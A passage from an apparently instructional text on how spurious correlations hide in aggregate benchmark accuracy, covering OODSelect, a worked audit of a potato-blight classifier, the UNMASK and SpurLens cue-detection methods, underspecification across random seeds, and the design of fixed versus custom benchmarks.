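A benchmark can also contain a harmful shift and still show accuracy on the line, if the shift affects only a minority of the test examples. Suppose a cue matches the label throughout the familiar data. In the shifted data it still matches in 80% of cases but points to the wrong label in the other 20%. A model that uses only the core feature is right 80% of the time everywhere. A second model relies on the cue, and is right 95% of the time where the cue holds and 40% of the time where it is reversed. Its accuracy on the shifted data is

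$$0.8 \times 95\% + 0.2 \times 40\% = 84\%.$$

The second model wins on the familiar data and on the shifted data. Adding a third model, halfway between the two, gives this table:

| Model | Familiar data | All shifted data | Cue reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature only | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Some reliance on the cue | 87.5% | 82% | 60% |
| Heavy reliance on the cue | 95% | 84% | 40% |

In the first two columns of figures, models that are more accurate on familiar data are also more accurate on shifted data. In the last column, the order is the opposite. The order of the average accuracies changes only if the cue is reversed in more than about 27% of the shifted cases, since $95 - 55r$ equals 80 when $r$, the share of reversed cases, is about 0.27.

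Which model is better depends on how harmful the errors are. For sorting holiday photographs, 84% is probably better than 80%. If the cue is a chest drain and the reversed cases are patients with an untreated collapsed lung, the first model is the safer choice for an emergency department.

### Searching for the hidden subsets

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to find such cases without labels for the cue. It works as follows:

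1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the familiar data, and measure each model's accuracy on new familiar examples.
2. Record which of the shifted examples each model classifies correctly.
3. Choose a subset size $S$, and give every shifted example $j$ a selection weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1.
4. Adjust the weights by gradient descent to minimise

$$\text{corr}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{familiar}},\, \text{acc}_{\text{subset}}\big) + \lambda\Big(S - \sum_j s_j\Big)^2.$$

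The first term is the correlation, across models, between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on the selected examples. The second keeps the size of the subset close to $S$. The researchers then measured the correlation again with models they had not used to choose the subset. This matters because examples chosen for one model's errors can make that model look worse than it is, as with the photographs in CounterAnimal.

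The table shows the largest subset they found for each dataset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower. The percentages are calculated from the sizes.

| Dataset | Shifted examples | Largest subset | Share | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% | 1,800 |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% | 710 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% | 944 |
| VLCS (objects in photographs) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% | 4,200 |
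| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% | 944 |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% | 2,980 |
| PACS (objects in four styles) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% | 2,804 |

The chest X-ray models learned from four collections to distinguish images with any abnormality from images with none. The shifted images came from a fifth collection, in Boston. The correlation between accuracy on familiar images and accuracy on shifted images was 0.86 for all the Boston images, but −0.60 for the subset of 55,000. For Terra Incognita, where the shifted photographs come from a new camera location, the correlation was 0.89 overall and −0.77 on a subset of 1,000.

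Several checks suggest that the reversals are real. The correlation stayed strongly positive on random subsets and was usually positive on the examples least similar to the training images. It was near zero on the examples that models most often got wrong, so the method had not simply collected hard cases. When the researchers chose the chest X-ray subset with some families of networks and tested it on others, the correlation became weaker but stayed negative, which suggests that different types of network share some but not all of the weakness.

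### How much of the data is affected?

The shares in the table are easy to misread. *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, a news article by Jarvis about the work, quotes one of the researchers, Marzyeh Ghassemi, as saying that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". A correlation of −0.3 is much weaker than that, because accuracy on familiar data then explains only 9% of the variation in accuracy on the subset. The best model on familiar data may be far from the worst on the subset.

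A large subset can also contain many examples that don't contribute to the reversal. Suppose every model correctly classifies 50,000 of the 55,000 images in a subset, but on the other 5,000, the better a model is on familiar data, the worse it does. The correlation over the whole subset would still be strongly negative, because correlation measures how consistent a trend is, not how large it is. The 77% figure is therefore an upper limit on the share of X-rays on which better models do worse, and the true share could be far smaller.

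The cause of the reversal is also uncertain. Salaudeen and colleagues attribute it to spurious correlations, but wrong labels could produce the same pattern. In a task with two classes, a model that classifies 90% of patients correctly will match a wrong label only 10% of the time, while a model that classifies 70% correctly will match one 30% of the time, so the better model scores lower on mislabelled images. The check that uses the most often misclassified examples does not rule this out, because nearly all models fail on those examples, leaving little variation to correlate.

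Images without an abnormality made up 39% of the chest X-ray subset and 38% of the full set, so the reversal does not come from selecting mostly one class. The subset differed significantly from the full set in patients' sex and race, in how many images showed support devices such as tubes, and in a category of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs, which rose from 61% to 68%. These differences fit an explanation based on spurious features, especially given what other studies found about chest drains, but they do not identify the cue the models used.

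For ordinary photographs, the researchers had no such records, so they asked AI models to describe what set the selected images apart. The answers for Terra Incognita included frost, motion blur and glare, but the researchers did not find the descriptions consistent or robust. Some of the features may be impossible to put into words, and the same may be true of the patterns that reveal a patient's race in an X-ray.

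A correlation can hold on average in a new setting and still lead a model to make more mistakes about some people. Salaudeen and colleagues give the example of gender and occupation. Their correlation is common in the real world, so it will appear in both the training data and the test data. A model that relies on it will score well but make more mistakes about the people who do not fit the pattern. A user who cares only about the average could still reasonably argue that such a correlation is not spurious under the definition based on distribution shift.

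### The same subsets with vision-language models

The selected examples are specific to the models used to find them. When the researchers tested vision-language models not trained on these datasets, the correlation between accuracy on the familiar data and on the selected subset was positive in every case. It ranged from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon17, and was 0.94 on the chest X-rays.

The researchers warn against reading this as robustness. Both sets are unfamiliar to a model that learned from other data, so there is no reason for the split between them to matter. Or the models may have seen both sets during training, since many of the datasets are public. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan et al., 2025) found that training examples from the same domain as the test images explain a significant part of CLIP's performance on such tests. A vision-language model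 may have its own weak spots among the same Boston X-rays, but finding them would require a new search with models trained the same way as that model.

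## Designing a benchmark or a dataset audit

Different models are vulnerable to different features, so a developer cannot assume that a list of harmful features from another benchmark fits a new model. A dataset audit, a systematic search for features that models may use against the purpose of the task, has to consider the intended model and its use as well as the data.

### The steps of an audit

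An auditor can work in this order:

1. State the task and the deployment conditions, including who will use the model, on what inputs, what else they will know and which mistakes matter most.
2. List candidate features. Useful sources are the people who collected the data, experts in the field and automated searches.
3. Measure how strongly each candidate correlates with the label.
4. Measure how easily the intended kind of model learns each candidate, and how easily it learns the core feature.
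5. Change the candidate feature, keep the rest of the input the same, and measure how much the trained model's outputs change.
6. Decide whether that reliance is acceptable under the stated conditions.
7. Repeat the work when the data, the model or the use changes.

Measuring how easily a model learns each feature, for instance by prediction depth, helps developers decide which features to test first. But testing whether the trained model relies on a feature requires changing that feature. If the reliance is unacceptable, developers need a mitigation method, and Bell and colleagues' closest-benchmark rule is one way to choose it.

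### Blighted leaves on blue trays

Suppose a farming cooperative wants a phone app that distinguishes blighted potato leaves from healthy ones. Growers will photograph leaves in their fields, and the worst mistake the app can make is to miss a case of blight. The training set has 10,000 photographs from the cooperative's laboratory, and half of them show blighted leaves.

The laboratory staff point out two suspicious features. Every photograph includes a small printed tag, and the tags of blighted leaves usually begin with a 7. Staff also tended to put blighted leaves on blue trays and healthy ones on white trays. The tag's first digit alone predicts the label 96% of the time, and the tray's colour alone 80%. An auditor who looked only at these figures would consider the tag the greater danger.

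The cooperative is considering two networks, a large one pretrained on plant photographs and a small one that is trained from scratch and can run on old phones. Both shrink the photographs so much that the digits blur. The auditor trains each kind of network to predict one feature at a time from 1,000 photographs in which the features are unrelated to each other. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

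| Network | Blight | Tray colour | First digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, pretrained | 93% | 99% | 52% |
| Small, from scratch | 74% | 98% | 51% |

Neither network can read the tag. Both can easily detect the tray, but the disease is much harder for the small network to detect than the tray.

The auditor then takes the two networks that the cooperative trained on its original photographs and tests them on 400 new leaves. Staff photograph each leaf on both trays and with both kinds of tag, which gives 1,600 pictures. The table shows how often the networks diagnose the leaf correctly.

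| Network | Tray agrees with label | Tray conflicts | Tag agrees with label | Tag conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, pretrained | 94% | 92% | 93% | 93% |
| Small, from scratch | 94% | 58% | 76% | 76% |

Although the tag correlates more strongly with the label than the tray does, it is benign for the large network, whereas the tray is harmful for the small one. An ordinary test set drawn from the laboratory's own photographs would partly hide this difference, because the tray agrees with the label in 80% of them and the small network would score 86.8%. The small network would score 76% at a laboratory that used the trays at random, and only 65.2% at one where the tray agreed with the label 20% of the time. The large network's score would stay between 92% and 94%.

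There are no trays in a potato field, so none of these figures predicts how well the app will work there, and the auditor also needs photographs from growers. Still, the cooperative should reject the small network for this use, because a network that treats blue as a sign of disease could be misled by a blue glove. The small network also has limited value for sorting leaves in the original laboratory, even though the correlation holds there. A blue tray in the laboratory means that a worker already suspected blight, much as a chest drain means that a doctor has already made a diagnosis, so the network's predictions would partly repeat the workers' own judgment.

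A year later, the cooperative replaces the large network with a multimodal model that reads small print. The photographs and the 96% correlation have not changed, but the tag may now do harm, so the auditor has to test it again.

In theory, too, a correlation in the training data doesn't always lead a model to use it, and using it doesn't always cause errors. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (2026) analyses a model with one stable signal and one shortcut, whose correlation with the label varies between families of data. With noise, the model switches to the shortcut when the shortcut's average correlation in training exceeds a threshold $\gamma$. It then fails on a new family only if the correlation there is below $\gamma$, and does worse than chance if the correlation is negative. If $\gamma$ is 0.5, for instance, a model trained at a correlation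 of 0.8 adopts the shortcut, which harms it on a family with a correlation of 0.3 but not on one with 0.6.

### Finding and testing patterns in text

Re-photographing a leaf is easy compared with changing one property of a sentence without changing its meaning. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate both the search for suspicious patterns in text and the test of whether a classifier uses them. The procedure has four parts:

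1. GPT-4o reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that is true or false for any example.
2. The program removes faulty and duplicate patterns. It keeps those that correlate with a label in one part of the data and again in a separate part, then selects the ten with the best combination of strength, frequency and precision.
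3. It looks at examples that contain the pattern but have a different label. If the classifier predicts the associated label there more often than it does without the pattern, the pattern goes on to the last test.
4. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern but keep the label. Code checks that the pattern has gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the label. The pattern counts as used if the probability of the associated label falls by more than three percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

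The search on MultiNLI began with 625 candidates. The final test confirmed nine of the ten selected patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The table shows five of the ten. The odds ratio is the odds of the associated label when the pattern is present, divided by the odds when it is absent.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | not confirmed | not confirmed |
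| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | used | not confirmed |
| More than two shared words | entailment | 3.49 | 106 | used | used |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | neutral | 3.26 | 93 | used | used |
| Negation word in hypothesis | contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | used | used |

Ravuru and Srivastava take the first row as a sign that a strong correlation does not guarantee that a model uses the feature. The evidence for that pattern is thin because there were only 27 pairs to test. Removing it lowered the probability of "contradiction" by 7.4 points on average, almost as much as the 7.9 points for negation words. They estimate that the test had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed in BERT. About 80 pairs would have raised that chance to 80%. An unconfirmed pattern is therefore not necessarily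 benign, and an audit should report how large an effect it could have missed.

The second row is better evidence because BERT and RoBERTa were trained on the same data and tested on the same 78 edits. The edits clearly changed BERT's predictions (p = 0.0025) but hardly affected RoBERTa's (p = 0.91 in the run reported in detail).

In film reviews, the search found words such as "terrible" and "superb", and the test confirmed none of the 13 patterns it could examine. Ravuru and Srivastava regard this as correct, because such words express the sentiment that the model is supposed to detect. But the result is partly due to the test's design. Replacing "terrible" with "dreadful" removes the pattern but keeps the sentiment, so a model that depends heavily on negative words in general would still give the same answer.

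The procedure also cannot show which patterns a model ought to ignore, so someone has to judge each confirmed pattern against the task. In CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic comments, the procedure confirmed that BERT used mentions of race, religion and sexual orientation, which most people would want it to ignore. The largest effect, a fall of 66.8 points, came from removing insults such as "idiot". An insult is often what makes a comment toxic, so it seems reasonable for a model to use it, as it was with "terrible" in a film review.

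Searching for patterns rather than single words helped. The ten words with the strongest statistical link to toxicity were all insults, while the patterns from GPT-4o included six of the eight identity groups that the dataset's makers had labelled, all but "male" and "female". When Ravuru and Srivastava used the patterns to define groups and retrained BERT's last layer on balanced data, worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, about the same as an earlier study achieved with hand-labelled groups.

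The method can find only cues that someone can write as a line of code, so it misses cues such as a writer's style. An edit may also change more than the intended pattern. When several patterns occurred together, the program usually removed them all at once, so the measured effect is an upper limit on the effect of each one. A person who checked 100 accepted edits found that 94 had kept the correct label.

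### Cues for multimodal models

*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) automates a similar search for models that answer questions about images. For each type of object, GPT-4 proposes things that often appear near it and discards those that are part of the object. An object detector scores a large set of photographs for each proposed cue. SpurLens then takes the 50 or 100 highest-scoring photographs and the same number of the lowest-scoring, and asks the model in three wordings whether the object is present. It does this separately for photographs with and without the object. The cue with the largest difference in the model's answers between high-scoring and low-scoring photographs counts as the strongest for that object.

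Llama-3.2 recognised 96% of fire hydrants in street scenes but 83% in unusual places such as a warehouse. In pictures without a hydrant, it was seven times as likely to report one if the picture showed a street. Across 80 types of object in the image collection COCO, removing the strongest cue was associated with a drop in recognition of 10.5 to 20.4 percentage points in the five models tested. In photographs without the object, the models reported it at least five times as often when the cue was present.

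SpurLens never edits a photograph, so, like the ranking of otter photographs, it can show that the cue is associated with the errors but not that the cue causes them. Ravuru and Srivastava also count it among the methods that stop short of causal verification. Hosseini and colleagues came closer to an intervention by masking the parts of the image that contained the object. Qwen2-VL still reported the object in 35.3% of COCO images with the cue and 15.1% of those without it. However, the masked images are unlike ordinary photographs, and the model also reported the object in 5.5% of completely black images.

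Choosing the largest difference also exaggerates it. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and 20 unrelated cues have no effect. With 100 photographs in each group, the largest of the 20 differences would still average about eight points. Hosseini and colleagues report that their results differ significantly from a random baseline, so chance doesn't fully explain them. Still, a second set of photographs would give a fairer estimate of each cue's effect. They also warn against using the results to compare models. Each model's score comes from its own set of strongest cues.

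The search can also miss cues, because it excludes anything the detector handles badly, such as sunlight, and needs a collection in which the cue is sometimes present and sometimes absent. Identifying a cue did not make it easy to correct. When the researchers told Qwen2-VL which cue was strongest, the difference in its recognition accuracy on one dataset grew from 6.2 to 8.1 points.

### Equal scores, different models

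An audit of one model may not apply to another trained on the same data with the same procedure. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data. These models can behave very differently on other data. Which one a developer gets can depend on an arbitrary choice such as the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples.

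Forecasting an epidemic shows how this happens. In a standard model, each infected person transmits the disease at a rate $\beta$ per day and stays infectious for $D$ days on average. Early case numbers grow at the rate

$$\beta - \frac{1}{D}.$$

A disease with $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 10$ grows at 0.2 per day, and so does one with $\beta = 0.7$ and $D = 2$. The two look the same in early data, but at the peak about 30% of the population is infected in the first case and about 5% in the second. A program that fits the model to early cases will return one pair or the other depending on where its search starts.

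D'Amour and colleagues found similar behaviour in large networks. They trained 50 ResNet-50s on ImageNet with different seeds. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on the ordinary test images but 2.4 points on heavily pixelated images. Accuracy on the ordinary images did not reliably predict which networks would do best on the pixelated ones.

Reliance on a spurious feature also varied from model to model. The researchers pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. All 100 models agreed with human ratings about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90. The researchers then checked whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" than to "a woman is walking", and repeated the test for other jobs. The correlation between these preferences and the share of women in each job ranged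 from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models.

This differs from the case in which the most accurate model for the training data has to use the spurious feature. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of photographs in which doctors had drawn ink marks around suspicious skin lesions. The marks may contain information that the rest of the picture lacks, so any well-trained network can gain accuracy by using them, and changing the seed will not help. When a procedure is underspecified, the developer may be able to avoid the feature without losing accuracy. In a preliminary test with a model that predicts kidney injury, removing the time of day from the hospital records left ordinary accuracy unchanged, although models trained with it had relied on it to different degrees.

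Later results suggest that how much a model relies on a feature varies more across seeds than whether it relies on it at all. Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT and RoBERTa with three seeds each and reached the same verdict on every MultiNLI pattern each time. But when they trained BERT with one mitigation method, the standard deviation across seeds was 0.15 points on MultiNLI and 2.87 on HANS, which tests reliance on word overlap. Three seeds are few, and each model's runs all started from the same pretrained weights, so they don't capture the effect of the pretraining seed, which D'Amour and colleagues found also matters.

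*Trust Me, I Know the Way* (2025) trained an ensemble of networks to recognise digits in images where colour predicted the class perfectly. When the networks were shown a digit that was absent from training, they gave fully confident but conflicting answers for virtually every image. Disagreement between retrained copies could therefore be an easily obtained warning that the data leave something important undecided. Agreement is less informative, because all the copies may use the same spurious feature.

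An auditor has to decide whether to audit one model or the procedure that produces it. A single model needs its own test before release, whatever earlier models scored. To judge the procedure, the auditor has to train several models with it, and a handful may not be enough. If one training run in five produced a harmful model on average, five runs would produce no harmful model about a third of the time ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$).

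### Building a benchmark for many models

The designer of a benchmark doesn't know which models people will test on it, which makes it hard to choose examples. When an ImageNet model replaced the CLIP model that had selected CounterAnimal's photographs, the ranking reversed. It is safer to select examples with models from several families, then report results separately for the models used in the selection and for all others. The documentation should name the selecting models and their prompts, so that later users can tell whether a low score might come from the selection. However, a rule that keeps only examples on which several families fail will discard cues that mislead just one of them.

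Selecting by errors alone also misses correct answers that a model reached through the background. Agarwal and colleagues show a photograph that CLIP correctly labelled "water ouzel" mainly because of the surrounding water. Changing one factor at a time can reveal such cases, but it requires many more images. Their COVAR dataset starts with 33,000 images of objects on new backgrounds and adds 11 versions of each, for a total of 396,000. A designer who edits images should also include a control, such as moving an object to a background much like its original one. Any accuracy lost there must come from the editing.

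Results should include the accuracy and the number of examples for every group. With only the small leaf network's average accuracy of 86.8%, a reader would miss its 58% accuracy on leaves whose tray conflicts with the label. The number of examples matters because accuracy on small groups is noisy, as it seems to be in NICO++.

A benchmark also needs a rule for when to retire it. Hosseini and colleagues left out Waterbirds and CelebA because these datasets were designed for classifiers trained on them and do not challenge multimodal models that answer without such training. Both may still be useful for small networks trained from scratch, so a designer can retire a test for one kind of model and keep it for another.

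Training on a benchmark can also make its scores misleading. When *Escaping the SpuriVerse* fine-tuned two vision-language models on more kinds of spurious correlation, accuracy rose on kinds the models had not seen but fell on ordinary questions. The paper suggests that the models may have learned a new shortcut. A benchmark with only misleading images would have shown only the improvement, so benchmarks should include ordinary images too.

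### The case for fixed benchmarks

Custom audits are expensive, and their results are hard to compare. If two companies test their models on different images, nobody can say which model is more robust. A company that designs its own test may also leave out the cue on which its model fails, deliberately or not. With a fixed public benchmark, companies test on the same images and can't choose which cues to leave out.

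Many models also share spurious features, so it is worth running the same test on different models. The weaknesses of 89 mostly ImageNet-trained models were strongly correlated, and bird feeders led ImageNet classifiers to predict "hummingbird". SpurLens independently identified "feeder" as the strongest cue that made LLaVA, a multimodal chatbot, report birds that were not there. Testing for well-known cues like this one is an easy first check for almost any image model.

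Benchmark scores are harder to compare, however, if each model comes from a single training run. D'Amour and colleagues tested their five pretrained copies of BERT, which differed only in their random seed, on StereoSet, a benchmark of social stereotypes. The copies' scores spanned 3.35 points, more than the gap between the top six models on the public leaderboard, which differed in size, design and training data. They conclude that a result on such a test describes one trained model, not a type of network, and suggest standardising how people build tests for an application rather than the tests themselves.

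How well a fixed test works also depends heavily on the choice of test. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) ranks popular question-answering models trained on the dataset SQuAD. One ranking uses the models' reliance on five known shortcuts, such as choosing an answer because it is close to words from the question. The paper measures this reliance by comparing accuracy on SQuAD questions that a shortcut can solve with accuracy on those it cannot. The other rankings use accuracy on SQuAD itself and on five other datasets. The paper measures agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones.

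| Dataset used to rank the models | Agreement with ranking by shortcut reliance |
|---|---|
| NewsQA | 0.75 |
| SQuAD (ordinary test) | 0.70 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 |

TriviaQA did best, with an agreement above 0.8. But two of the five outside datasets, which researchers had used to measure how well models generalise, did far worse than the ordinary test. One reason may be that the datasets share shortcuts. A model trained on TriviaQA relied on SQuAD's shortcuts almost five times as much as one trained on SQuAD. The comparison somewhat favours SQuAD, because the measure of shortcut reliance uses the same SQuAD questions as the ordinary test.

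These results support using fixed benchmarks that have been checked against known failures, but they don't support assuming that any unfamiliar dataset will work. Štefánik and colleagues found that one well-chosen dataset could match the shortcut ranking better than an average over all five. Maintainers could therefore keep a fixed core for comparisons and add a dated supplement each year, chosen using current models. If new models ranked differently on the core and the supplement, the maintainers would have reason to look for cues that the core no longer covers.
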